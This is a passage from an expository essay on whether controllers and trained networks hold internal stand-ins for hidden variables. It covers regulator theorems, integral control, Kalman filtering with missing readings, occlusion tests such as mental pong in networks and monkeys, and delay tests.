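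This inference seems too quick, because R is an average over a whole fall. A controller that needed to store one bit, such as the direction of drift, for 12 of the 20 steps would average 0.6 bits, but it would still fail without that bit. Albantakis's stronger objection is that R is only a correlation between internal states and features of the world that the experimenter has picked. It does not show that the information affects what the agent does. To test that, an experimenter has to change the signal.

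Marstaller and colleagues have some indirect evidence that the Markov brains used stored information. As the brains evolved, their sensors carried less information about the next motor command, although the commands stayed about as varied. The gates were deterministic, so something stored in the brains must have been driving the motors. But this doesn't show what was stored, or whether it was the information that R measured.

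### A bit that shows on alternate steps

In the same experiment, R was larger when the experimenters compared the internal states with the world one step earlier than with the present world. R was larger still at two steps earlier, then dropped at three. The experimenters interpreted this as a sign of memory, which the task requires. It may also mean that some of what R measures is an out-of-date trace of the world rather than an estimate of its current state.

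In a much simpler example, the environment is a single bit, 0 or 1, whose starting value is set by a fair coin toss. At every step it flips with some fixed probability. The sensor shows the bit on even-numbered steps and a blank on odd-numbered ones. An experimenter finds R by averaging over all steps and many runs, each with a new coin toss. On even steps the sensor already shows the bit's value, so no internal signal can add information about it. On odd steps the blank leaves a full bit of uncertainty.

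A purely reactive signal copies the sensor reading, even when the reading is blank, so its R is 0. If the bit flips with probability 0.1 per step, a signal that stores the last visible value matches the hidden bit 90% of the time and carries 0.53 bits of information about it. The bit is hidden on only half the steps, so this signal's R is about 0.27 bits.

If the bit flips at every step, the stored value is always the opposite of the hidden bit, so an observer who knows this can infer the hidden bit perfectly. The signal therefore carries 1 bit on every hidden step, and R is 0.5 bits, the highest score possible in this world. But on visible steps the stored value matches the world's bit, and anything that kept reading the signal that way would be wrong on every hidden step.

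| Internal signal | Chance of a flip per step | R in bits | Correct on hidden steps, read at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the current reading | any | 0 | no value to read |
| Stored last value | 0.1 | 0.27 | 90% |
| Stored last value | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Stored last value | 0.9 | 0.27 | 10% |
| Stored last value | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Stored last value, inverted during the gap | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |

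R is the same for the last two rows, although one describes an out-of-date trace and the other a correct estimate of the present. Mutual information depends only on how well an observer who has learned the relation between two variables could predict one from the other, not on which value of the signal goes with which value of the world. Comparing the signals with the previous step doesn't distinguish them either, since each also carries 0.5 bits about that step. An occlusion test solves this by fixing the readout while the bit is visible and keeping it unchanged when the bit is hidden.

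### What past readings already contain

R discounts only what the sensors currently show. If the observer had a log of every reading the system has received and every action it has taken, how much more could the internal signal reveal about the environment?

A controller's internal state M tells an observer nothing more about the environment's state E if the observer has a complete log of past and present readings and past actions, and if the controller's starting state was independent of the environment's. In symbols, I(E;M | all past and present readings, all past actions) = 0. If the controller is deterministic and the observer knows its starting state, the log fixes M, so seeing M adds no information. If the controller has internal random noise, the log no longer fixes M, but the noise can affect the environment only through the controller's actions, which the log includes. In the alternating-bit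 example, when the chance of a flip is 0.1, an observer who remembers the last visible value has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the hidden one, and seeing the controller's stored copy does not reduce it.

So a signal is decoupled only from the present input. Degenaar and Myin could reply that the woman in the moved-sideboard example is only responding after a delay, and in this sense the same is true of every stand-in. But the stored bit and the inverted bit come from the same past reading, and only one of them is right about the present. A useful stand-in differs from a mere trace in how the system uses past input.

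The stricter quantity might still be useful as a check. If it were above zero, the log would probably be missing an input, such as a second thermometer in the wall. But estimating it takes a lot of data, because even 20 steps of a one-bit sensor allow more than a million different histories.

### When regulation requires stored information

Plenty of thermostats work tolerably well with no memory at all. To see when a regulator needs one, take a room whose temperature x obeys

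x′ = −x + u + d,

where x′ is the rate of change per hour, u is the heating and d is the disturbance. Both u and d are in degrees, according to how much each would eventually change the temperature. The target is 20. With no disturbance, constant heating of 20 holds the room there.

A purely reactive controller might set u = 20 + 4(20 − x). In a cold spell with d = −5, the room settles at 19 degrees with heating of 24. In a colder one with d = −8, it settles at 18.4 degrees with heating of 26.4. The heating differs only because the thermometer reading differs, so an observer who has seen the reading learns nothing more about the weather from the controller, and R is zero.

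To hold the room at exactly 20 degrees, the heating has to be 25 in the milder spell and 28 in the colder one. The thermometer would then read 20 in both. A controller that responds only to the current reading would give the same output in both spells, so a controller that holds the room at 20 has to store something as well.

An integral controller does this with the rule u′ = k(20 − x), where k is a positive constant. The heating rises while the room is too cold, falls while it is too warm, and stops changing only when the error is zero. The heating settles at u = 25 when d = −5 and at u = 28 when d = −8. Kennaway simulated a controller of this kind, which is why its action followed a disturbance it could not sense.

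If the two cold spells are equally likely, R for the disturbance is 1 bit once the controller has settled, because the reading is 20 in both cases and the stored value identifies which one is occurring. R for the temperature is zero, since the thermometer already shows it. As regulation improves, the reading carries less information about the disturbance, so the stored value adds more.

As with the furnace in Kennaway's candle example, different causes can produce the same stored value. If there is no cold spell but the heater delivers only 80 percent of the heat it should, the stored value also settles at 25, because 0.8 × 25 = 20. The value reliably carries the command needed to keep the room at 20 degrees, whatever the reason. Whether an observer can infer anything about the weather from this command depends on what else can vary.

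### What the regulator theorems prove

The best-known claim that regulators need models comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They assume that a system's state and a regulator's action together determine an outcome, and they consider regulation better when the outcomes have lower entropy.

Conant and Ashby begin their proof by supposing that in one particular state of the system, the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Shifting some probability from one action to the other, in the right direction, would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy, which means the regulator was not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state therefore lead to the same outcome, and an engineer could remove all but one of them without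 loss. The simplified regulator assigns a single action to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call this assignment a model.

This result is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby themselves say that an unnecessarily complicated regulator can be just as successful without being a model in this sense. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the assignment could give the same action to every state. A thermostat that switches on below 20 degrees and off above it has an assignment of the required kind but stores nothing. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that the regulator hits its target, since the temperature of a room that stays at 5 degrees all winter has zero entropy.

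Conant and Ashby also thought that correcting errors was a primitive way to regulate. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain generates heat only after the blood has cooled. Sensors in the skin detect cold air before the blood cools, which in principle allows perfect regulation. In the heated room, a controller with an outdoor sensor could similarly set u = 20 − d and hold 20 degrees without any error. But if the heater weakened to 80 percent, this controller would leave the room at 15 degrees in the milder cold spell, while an integral controller would raise its command to 31.25 and bring the room back to 20.

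The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published in 1976, concerns robust regulation in linear systems whose disturbances and targets follow known linear dynamics. Under this principle, a controller that brings the error to zero, and continues to do so after small changes in certain properties of the system, must use feedback from the regulated variable and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances and targets. Wonham (2018) describes error feedback and the internal model as both necessary and sufficient for robust linear regulators.

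A constant disturbance has trivial dynamics because it keeps its value. The integral controller's stored value also stays constant when the error is zero, and this is the copy of the dynamics that the principle requires. That copy is not enough for other disturbances. If d swings by 3 degrees either way about every 12.6 hours, an integral controller with k = 0.25 lets the temperature swing by 3 degrees too, slightly more than the 2.7 degrees under constant heating. To remove the swing entirely and robustly, the controller would need an internal oscillator with the same period.

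The principle shows that some regulators must store information beyond the current reading. But they only have to model the pattern of outside influences, and this need not give them any state that represents the temperature. The principle also doesn't cover a controller that is allowed to leave a small error, as most thermostats are.

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about a different sort of system. They consider agents that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals, and that always succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. A researcher can then work out the agent's surroundings from its choices alone. Suppose an action has some unknown probability P of opening a door. The researcher offers the agent a choice between two goals: to try the action many times and have it work at most r times, or to try it equally often and have it work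 more than r times. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. If there are 100 tries and P is 0.7, a perfect agent changes its choice when r reaches about 70, and this gives P away. In general the researcher's estimate is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

which is about 0.07 for P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1. In tests on a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

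The theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary thermostat, because a thermostat has a single goal. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step need not encode any of these probabilities. Their agents see the full state of the world at every moment, so R for that state is zero, however much their choices reveal about how the world works. Knowing how a room cools is different from having a state that keeps track of its temperature. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the first kind of knowledge, but Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show how the agent uses that knowledge.

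*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment. The proof doesn't require these agents to track what is hidden. The best agent in the proof needs the right probabilities to choose its first move, but its later actions don't depend on where it is. It can act at random until the required events have happened, so, as Cifuentes points out, it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has.

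Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closest to saying when memory is necessary. In this setting, an agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. In both cold spells the integral controller's room is now at 20 degrees, and the agent bets on whether the room would get warmer if the heating were fixed at 26.5. It would get warmer in the milder spell and colder in the harder one. Suppose the weather is steady enough for the right bet to win 90 percent of the time in each. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the two cases has to bet the same way in both, so whichever way it bets, it wins half the time on average, 44 percent less often than the best possible agent. An agent with a smaller shortfall must have stored something that distinguishes the cases.

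The theorem is about bets, but the argument also applies to heating, which has to be 25 in one case and 28 in the other. A regulator needs stored information when two situations give the same current reading but call for different actions. Nayebi stresses that an agent need not store the difference if no task depends on it. The theorem also requires only that the memory distinguish the situations, whatever labels it uses, so the inverted bit and the uninverted one would pass equally well.

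Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers every regulator in a wide class by letting an observer supply the model. The observer looks for a set of good combined states of the controller and its surroundings that the whole system never leaves once inside. For each state of the controller, the observer lists the states of the surroundings paired with it in the set and treats that list as the controller's belief. Such a set exists exactly when these beliefs can change consistently, meaning that each new belief allows for everything that would follow from the old belief, the action and the new reading.

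For the settled integral controller, the set could have just two members. The temperature is 20 in both, and the stored value is 25 when the disturbance is −5 and 28 when it is −8. A stored value of 25 then counts as the belief that the room is at 20 degrees and the disturbance is −5. By the same standard, a doorstop has a belief that never changes, because it has only one state. Virgo and colleagues accept this, saying that some models are trivial. They also hold that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, which makes the theorem a poor guide to what any particular signal does.

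The beliefs also depend on the loop staying intact. Suppose the thermometer fails while the stored value is 25, and the controller treats the missing reading as an error of zero. If the disturbance then moves from −5 to −8, the room cools to 17 degrees, but nothing in the controller changes and the stored value stays at 25. That combination is outside the set the observer started from, so the theorem no longer applies.

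## Occlusion tests: hiding the variable while it keeps changing

In an occlusion test, the experimenter hides a variable from the system while the variable keeps changing, and checks whether an internal signal changes with it. The test looks for a signal that follows the hidden variable better than the integral controller's stored value does when readings stop. The name comes from vision experiments in which an object passes behind a screen, or occluder, but disconnecting a thermometer or blanking a network's input serves the same purpose.

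### Fixing the readout

The experimenter first records the network while the variable is visible and trains a probe to estimate the variable from the recording. The experimenter then fixes the probe's weights, hides the variable, and keeps recording, applying the probe at every moment while the variable is hidden. This gives a series of estimates in the variable's own units, which the experimenter can compare with the true values because the variable is hidden only from the system.

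The probe is frozen before the gap because a probe trained during the gap can learn to calculate the hidden position itself, even if the network doesn't. Suppose a network stores a ball's last visible position p and its velocity v, and neither stored value changes while the ball is hidden. If the ball moves at constant velocity, it is at p + vt after t steps. A new probe trained on the third hidden step would learn to calculate p + 3v, and one trained on the fourth would learn p + 4v. Each would give the correct position for its step, although the network never updated the position it stored. A probe frozen before the gap would probably read p at every step, since that is the only position the network stores.

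A compromise is to train one probe on visible and hidden periods together and use it at every step. Its weights can't change from step to step, so it can't multiply v by the time. But it can still combine signals that each carry the position for only part of the time. Suppose unit A carries the position while the ball is visible and drops to zero when the ball disappears, and unit B does the reverse. A probe trained on both periods learns to add A and B, so it reads the position throughout. A probe trained only on visible periods has no basis for giving B any weight, so it reads zero during the gap.

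The stricter probe can be wrong about such a network. The network uses B in place of the missing reading if the part that sets the action also adds A and B, but B is only a by-product if the action depends on A alone. So if a fixed readout fails, the signal found in the light doesn't continue in the dark, but the network may still have something to replace it.

### A ball behind a screen

A readout that seems to follow the hidden variable also has to do so more accurately than some simple alternatives. For example, suppose a ball moves 2 units per step towards a wall at 14 and bounces straight back. If its last visible position is 10, its hidden positions over the next four steps are 12, 14, 12 and 10.

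| What the signal does | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the ball | 12 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Holds the last value | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Fades by half each step | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 9.7 |
| Continues in a straight line | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 3 |
| Depends only on elapsed time | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Jumps to the final position | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

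The row for elapsed time assumes that half the balls in the experiment move from position 10 towards the wall and half move in the other direction, reaching 8, 6, 4 and 2. A signal that encodes only the learned average position at each step has the same values for both groups.

Checking only the fourth step would make the held value look perfectly accurate, although it is right by accident. Checking only the first two steps would miss the difference between following the ball and continuing in a straight line, which gives 18 by the end. The experimenter therefore needs the whole time course to separate these mechanisms, and also a second trial, because holding the last value and jumping to the final position give identical rows in this one. In the second trial, the ball is last seen at 8 and its hidden positions are 10, 12, 14 and 12, so the held value is 8 and the final position is 12.

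A probe may also be reading a signal for the system's own movements instead of the hidden variable. For example, if a player moves a paddle along with the ball, the paddle's position will predict the ball's. The experimenter can keep the paddle still during the gap, or measure how well the readout still predicts the ball's position after controlling for the paddle's.

### How long a stand-in can last

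Random disturbances make a hidden variable harder to follow the longer it stays hidden, so demanding a perfect readout would be unfair. A state estimator is a fairer standard. At each step, it predicts the variable's next value from a model of how the variable changes. When a reading arrives, it moves the prediction part of the way towards the reading. The Kalman filter, the best-known state estimator, sets the size of this correction to minimize the expected squared error.

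Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) showed in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* that when readings go missing at random, a Kalman filter should skip the correction and carry its prediction forward. Suppose that at each step the variable is multiplied by A and receives a random push with variance Q, and that readings have random error with variance R. If P is the variance of the estimate's error, each prediction changes P to A²P + Q. When a reading arrives, the filter corrects its estimate by a fraction K = P/(P + R) of the gap between reading and prediction, which reduces P to (1 − K)P.

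One of their examples has A = −1.25, Q = 1 and R = 2.5, so the variable changes sign at every step and grows by a quarter. When readings arrive steadily, the standard deviation of the error just after a reading is about 1.2. It rises to 4.1 after four missed readings and to 16.6 after ten. The filter normally moves its estimate 56 percent of the way to a new reading, but after ten missed readings it moves more than 99 percent of the way. If a network works in a similar way, its readout should move a larger fraction of the way to the first new reading after a long gap than after a short one.

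Sinopoli and colleagues also found a threshold for how often readings must arrive. Let λ be the probability that a reading arrives at any given step. A missed reading multiplies the error variance by A², and this happens with probability 1 − λ. The average error variance therefore stays finite only if (1 − λ)A² is below 1, which means that λ must be above

1 − 1/A².

For A = −1.25 the threshold is 0.36. In a simulation of this system, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.4 reduced the error roughly a thousandfold. For systems with several variables, the same formula, applied to the fastest-growing pattern of change, gives only a lower bound on the threshold. *A characterization of the critical value for Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2008) addresses how to find the exact threshold.

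The threshold concerns variables that run away if left alone. Most room temperatures drift back toward an average instead, which can make an estimate of the current temperature look the same as a fading memory of the last reading. Suppose a room's temperature moves a fifth of the way back to its average at each step, so that A = 0.8. If the last reading was accurate and 5 degrees above average, the best estimates for the next three steps are 4, 3.2 and 2.6 degrees above average. A memory of that reading that decays at the same rate gives the same values. An occlusion test can't distinguish the estimate from the memory unless the room also changes for a reason the system has information about, such as a change in the heater's setting.

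Most experiments hide the variable once, for a set time, so a long-run average is also not quite what an experimenter needs. Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010), in *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*, study a more useful measure, the probability that the error variance stays within a chosen bound. The experimenter can run an ideal estimator through the same gap as the network. Once the ideal estimator does no better than the simple rivals, a failure by the network is no longer evidence against the network. Even before then, we should expect the network to do somewhat worse than the ideal estimator, because the engineer gives the estimator A, Q and R, while the network has to learn how the variable behaves.

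### Following a target that has vanished

Researchers ran tests of this kind on eyes and brains long before anyone tried them on trained networks. People and monkeys follow a moving target with smooth eye movements called pursuit. Researchers usually measure pursuit by its gain, the eye's velocity divided by the target's. Fukushima, Fukushima and colleagues (2013) report in *Cognitive processes involved in smooth pursuit eye movements* that gain is normally 0.9 to 1.0 for targets slower than 20 degrees per second. If the target vanishes, the eyes slow down but keep moving.

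In *Eye Tracking of Occluded Self-Moved Targets* (Danion, Mathew and Flanagan, 2017), 14 people swung a target from side to side with one hand while following it with their eyes. After about seven seconds the target disappeared, and they had to keep moving it and looking at where it would be. Average gain fell only from 0.74 to 0.61.

The eyes moved at much the same speed in every condition but were often looking in the wrong place. In some trials the target copied the hand exactly, and in others it moved as if a spring connected it to the hand. A robotic arm could let participants feel the forces involved. Gain did not differ significantly between these conditions, but the correlation between eye position and target position varied widely. It was about 0.7 when the hidden target copied the hand. With the spring, it was 0.30 for participants who could feel the forces and −0.01 for those who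 could not feel them. The second group's eyes led the target by 230 milliseconds on average, in a cycle of just over a second, and a lead of a quarter of a cycle is enough to reduce such a correlation to zero.

The break was also incomplete, because the hand still moved the target and the brain still had the commands it sent to the hand. When seven other people followed a target moved by a computer, smooth pursuit made up a smaller share of the distance their eyes travelled, both before and after the target vanished.

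The eyes may keep moving while the target is hidden because the brain feeds a copy of its eye-movement command back into the pursuit system, which would preserve the current velocity for a while. Fukushima and colleagues describe this loop as a volatile memory, and give reasons to think that the brain also has something more durable. The eyes often speed up again shortly before the target is due to return, and can exceed their earlier velocity if people expect it to come back faster. In one experiment, people saw a target for as little as 50 to 200 milliseconds before it vanished for up to 600. The target's speed and direction varied unpredictably, yet the eyes moved faster during the gap when the target had been faster.

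If people don't expect the target to return, their smooth eye velocity falls towards zero even when they try to keep following it. But saccades, which are quick eye movements, tend to bring the eyes back to the target's expected path. Anyone who measured only smooth velocity might wrongly conclude that the brain had lost the target.

To find the neurons responsible, Newsome, Wurtz and Komatsu (1988), in *Relation of cortical areas MT and MST to pursuit eye movements*, recorded from these two neighbouring areas of the monkey's visual cortex while the animals followed a dim spot in a dark room. They removed the visual motion by either switching the spot off briefly or moving it with the eye so that its image stayed still on the retina. Cells in the part of MT that handles the centre of gaze, which had been active during pursuit, usually fired less, whereas cells in the upper inner part of MST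 kept responding. A region on the outer side of MST contained both kinds of cell.

The MT cells behave like the metal strip in a thermostat, since their activity depends on current input. Newsome and colleagues trace the MST cells' activity to an input related to eye movement. For 92 percent of the pursuit cells they studied, the pursuit response began only after the eyes had started to move. The monkeys' eyes were still moving while the spot was off, so the MST cells' activity may have tracked the eyes rather than the hidden target. Separating the two possibilities would require a hidden target that moves while the eyes stay still, or at least move differently.

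### Mental pong in trained networks

Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri (2022), in *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*, built "mental pong", a task that people, monkeys and networks can all perform. A ball crosses a screen from left to right at constant speed and may bounce once off the top or bottom. The player moves a paddle up or down the right-hand edge to meet it. A large occluder hides the last part of the ball's path, so the ball is visible for about 1.2 seconds on average and hidden for about 0.9.

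A player can solve this task without following the hidden ball, because the ball's visible motion determines where it will end up. Suppose the ball in the earlier example is rising, with the wall at 14 as the top of the screen. A player who last saw it at height 10, rising 2 units per step with four steps to go, can add 8 to get 18. That is 4 units beyond the wall, so the ball will finish 4 units below it, at 10. This calculation skips the intermediate heights of 12, 14 and 12. A similar shortcut could work when people have to judge when a hidden object will arrive. Bosco, Delle Monache and colleagues (2015), in *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture*, describe an early theory that people estimate the time to contact once and then count down. They report that this theory generalizes poorly to objects moving sideways, which suggests that people may extrapolate the motion instead.

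Rajalingham and colleagues trained several hundred recurrent networks, whose activity at each step depends on their previous activity as well as on new input. Most had only 10 or 20 units. They received compressed video frames of the ball and had to output the right paddle position for the moment of interception. There were four training objectives:

- *Intercept only*: put the paddle in the right place.
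- *Visible position*: also report the ball's position while it is visible.
- *Shared readout*: also report its position throughout, through the same output channels in both periods.
- *Separate readouts*: also report its position throughout, but through different channels for visible and hidden periods.

The researchers then trained a new linear readout on each network's activity and measured its average error in locating the hidden ball. They trained it on visible and hidden periods together, so it was not strictly a fixed readout and could have added A and B as described earlier.

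Networks trained on any of the four objectives could do the task. The readout located the hidden ball less accurately in networks trained only to intercept, or to report only the visible ball, than in networks trained to report the ball's hidden position. Rajalingham and colleagues conclude that a network can compute the endpoint from earlier visual input without explicitly tracking the ball. Encoding the hidden position did not improve interception. The intercept-only networks missed by 1.72 degrees of visual angle on average, while the shared-readout networks missed by 2.25.

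The argument that the brain tracks the hidden ball comes from the pattern of errors. Twelve people and two monkeys played the same 200 combinations of starting position and velocity, and the researchers measured how far above or below the ball the paddle ended up in each. The monkeys had coped well with the occluder in their first session and later did equally well on their first attempts at new combinations, so they had probably not memorized the answers. Their errors correlated at 0.89 with the human errors after correction for noise, close to the 0.95 between different groups of people.

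Across the networks, how accurately the readout located the hidden ball explained 36 percent of the variation in how closely their errors resembled human errors, and 39 percent for monkey errors. Success at interception explained 1 percent or less. Smoother internal activity might have explained the resemblance, because the ball's position changes smoothly, so the researchers trained further networks to intercept the ball while keeping their activity slow and smooth. Their errors were more human-like than those of the intercept-only networks, but less so than those of the separate-readout networks.

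This is reasonable evidence that people and monkeys follow the hidden ball, but weaker evidence that networks do so without being trained to. The networks with the clearest position signal mostly had it because the researchers trained them to produce it. However, the researchers could also read the ball's velocity from the networks' activity throughout the hidden period, although none of the training objectives included velocity. A network with no visual input needs velocity information to update its estimate of the ball's position. The velocity signal seemed to be stronger in the networks trained to report the hidden position, which suggests that those networks were updating the position and not just storing an answer.

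The player regulates the distance between the paddle and the ball at the right-hand edge. The ball's position is not a regulated variable, because the player can't change it. The networks received no picture of the paddle, so they were not correcting a visible error. The task used by Danion and colleagues came closer to regulation, because participants moved the hidden target with their own hands.

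### Mental pong in the monkey brain

Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri (2025), in *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, tried to read the ball's position from the brain activity of two monkeys playing the game. They recorded 1,889 neurons in a frontal area that earlier work had linked to timing, using 79 of the 200 combinations. They averaged each neuron's activity over repeated trials and reduced the population's activity to 50 factors. They then trained a single linear readout on half the combinations to give the ball's position at every moment, and tested it on the other half.

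The readout's values correlated at 0.97 with the ball's horizontal position and at 0.83 with its vertical position. Accuracy did not differ significantly between visible and hidden periods. The vertical correlation is more impressive, though lower, because the ball always moves to the right. A signal that only measured elapsed time would therefore predict horizontal position fairly well, but it could not predict whether a particular ball was rising, falling or bouncing.

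The monkeys could move their eyes and the joystick freely, and both tended to move with the ball. The researchers could also read eye movements, hand movements and elapsed time from the same neurons. They therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how well the readout still predicts the ball after a linear adjustment for another variable. These stayed above 0.6 for every variable they adjusted for. In a separate analysis of single neurons, they divided the predictable part of each neuron's activity among the ball, the eyes and the hand. In both periods, the ball accounted for more on its own than either the eyes or the hand. These analyses separate the target from the animal's movements considerably better than the MST recordings do, but the researchers suggest repeating the experiment with the eyes held still.

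The readout used the same weights at every moment, so it could not have computed the ball's position itself by multiplying a stored velocity by the time. Rajalingham and colleagues also infer that the brain uses a common format for the visible and the hidden ball. That seems less secure, because they trained the readout on both periods, and it could have added two separate signals, like those of units A and B. The comparison with networks doesn't settle the matter, since the shared-readout and separate-readout networks resembled the neural activity about equally well. The data are public, so another researcher could train a readout on the visible periods alone and test whether it still works when the ball is behind the occluder.

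Even among the networks trained only to intercept, those that carried more information about the hidden ball had activity more like the monkeys'. This information accounted for 31 percent of the variation in similarity among these networks and 52 percent across all the networks. Some networks therefore seem to have come closer than others to tracking the ball without being trained to report its position.

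The monkeys may also have been using the shortcut. A readout could predict where the ball would finish from about 250 milliseconds after it began to move, long before it went behind the occluder, and the readout's errors partly matched the monkeys' own. None of the networks showed such an early prediction. The readout could have produced much of this prediction by combining signals for the ball's starting position and velocity, so the brain need not have computed the endpoint that early. But if it did, the paddle's movements might depend on that early prediction and not on the moment-by-moment signal. The researchers acknowledge that they can't decide this from recordings alone. Because they averaged over trials, they also can't check whether a wrong position signal on a particular trial goes with a paddle in the wrong place.

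### When the blank causes the failure

A network can also fail an occlusion test because of how the experimenter hides the variable. If the ball was always in view during training, a blank frame is a new kind of input and may push the network's activations into states that never arose in training. The network's mechanism for predicting the ball may be intact but not work in those states.

For example, suppose a unit receives a position signal s, which ranges from 0 to 2, from the rest of the network. It also receives 3 whenever a ball is in the frame. The unit subtracts 2 from the total and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. With a ball in view, the output is s + 1, so it carries the position exactly. With a blank frame, s − 2 is never above zero, so the output is zero for every position. The signal s may still be correct, but nothing that relies on this unit for the position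 can use it.

A blank can also have a milder effect. In the ball example, losing the ball's brightness might shift the readout up by 3, to 15, 17, 15 and 13. The average error is then 3, no better than continuing in a straight line, even though the signal turns at the right moment and correlates perfectly with the ball. It therefore helps to report both the error and the correlation. Any correction for the shift should come from separate trials, such as trials in which a stationary ball disappears, because a correction based on the test trials would amount to retraining the probe during the gap.

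Something similar may happen in animals. In *Evidence for Object Permanence in the Smooth-Pursuit Eye Movements of Monkeys*, Churchland, Chou and Lisberger (2003) switched off a moving target for 200 milliseconds while monkeys were following it. The monkeys' eyes slowed considerably even when the time and place of the gap were completely predictable. But it is unusual for a target to vanish in the open, since objects more often disappear behind other things. Churchland and colleagues also ran trials in which a physical occluder covered the target's path. Experimenters who test networks should also compare these two kinds of disappearance if the training data contained objects passing behind others.

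Another precaution is to include short gaps in training, so that blank input is familiar before the test. The mental pong networks were trained with an occluded ball on every trial, so novelty can't explain why the readout did worse on networks trained only to intercept the ball. But if success during the training gaps depends on following the variable, passing the test may show only that the network learned what it was trained to do. It would be better to keep the variable constant during the training gaps and let it change during the test, because a network that only holds the last value would then handle the training gaps but fail the test.

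The experimenter should also compare the activations during the gap with those from training. If the gap activations lie far outside the training range, and both the readout and the network's actions go wrong, the test shows very little. If the activations stay within that range and both still go wrong, the network probably has no stand-in for the variable over a gap of that length. If the actions still suit the hidden variable while the readout fails, something other than the candidate signal must be guiding the actions.

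## Delay tests: is the signal aligned with the present value or the late reading?

A blank input may disrupt a network just because the network has never received one. Delay tests avoid this problem by supplying real readings late. While a variable is changing, its present value differs from the late reading, so an experimenter can check which of the two an internal signal matches.

A survey of learned controllers, *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), defines a constant observation delay as o(t) = s(t − τ), so at time t the controller receives the state from τ steps earlier. In a simulation, the experimenter queues each reading and gives it to the network τ steps later. *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (2025) delayed readings this way for a simulated infant learning to touch a target, using delays of 0, 50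 and 200 milliseconds. The infant learned more slowly and moved more erratically when its readings were late.

Animals always sense the world with some delay. For a tennis player returning a 200 km/h serve, a delay of 50 milliseconds puts the ball 2.8 metres from where it seems to be, according to *Predictable motion is progressively extrapolated across temporally distinct processing stages*. Delay can also make a regulator keep correcting an error it has already removed. The integral controller that Kennaway simulated becomes unstable when its gain k times the delay exceeds π/2. With k = 100 per second, the limit is a delay of about 16 milliseconds. A regulator can stay stable by responding more gently, which allows larger errors, or by compensating for the delay.

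### Finding the best offset

To measure how well an internal signal compensates for delay, the experimenter trains several probes on it, each predicting the variable at a different time offset, such as five steps ago, now, or five steps ahead, and finds which offset scores highest. If readings arrive five steps late, the score should peak at −5 if the signal only tracks the readings, and near zero if it compensates for the delay.

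The variable has to change quickly enough for the peak to be visible. If it follows a sine wave with a period of 40 steps, a linear probe on the tracking signal scores 1 at an offset of −5 and only 0.5 at zero. With a period of 400 steps, the score at zero is 0.994, and a little noise would hide the difference. A sine wave is also ambiguous because it repeats. With the 40-step period, its value five steps ago is the negative of its value 15 steps ahead, so the probe also scores 1 at +15. An irregular variable is therefore a better choice.

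In *Forward estimation of movement state in posterior parietal cortex*, Mulliken, Musallam and Andersen (2008) studied two monkeys that steered a cursor with a joystick while keeping their eyes still. For each neuron, they calculated how much information its firing carried about the cursor's direction of movement at offsets from 120 milliseconds in the past to 120 in the future. Sensory feedback would take at least 30 to 90 milliseconds to reach the posterior parietal cortex, and a command leaving it would precede the movement by at least 90. The median best offset was 0 milliseconds in a simple reaching task and 30 milliseconds in the future when the monkeys had to avoid an obstacle. They conclude that many of the cells estimate the cursor's current or upcoming direction.

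That may be right, but a cell could have a peak near zero without estimating anything. Suppose it adds together a sensory signal that lags the movement by 60 milliseconds and a copy of a command that leads it by 90 milliseconds. If the movement is smooth and fairly slow, the sum lines up best with the movement 15 milliseconds in the future.

A probe trained separately for each time offset can also do the compensating itself, like a probe retrained while the variable is hidden. In *The Dorsal Visual System Predicts Future and Remembers Past Eye Position*, researchers trained a separate set of weights for each offset and could read eye positions from up to 400 milliseconds before the present to 400 milliseconds after it, using the same neurons. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) also trained a separate decoder for each offset, on a recurrent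 network that foraged in a simulated world, and could decode the agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. These results show what information is available but do not show that any one signal is aligned with the present.

One solution is to train a single probe while the variable is steady at various values. Past and present values are then the same, so the probe cannot learn to compensate for the delay. The experimenter freezes the probe, lets the variable move, and finds the time offset at which the probe's output best matches the variable.

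### Smith predictors and emulators

Suppose the thermometer in the heated room from earlier, where x′ = −x + u + d, lags by half an hour. The room has settled at 20 degrees with heating of 20. At time zero the controller raises the heating to 25. After half an hour the room has reached 21.97 degrees, but the thermometer still reads 20.

A Smith predictor, which the engineer Otto Smith proposed in 1957, handles this with a model of the room that runs on the controller's own commands. It estimates the present temperature as

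late reading + (model's temperature now − model's temperature half an hour ago).

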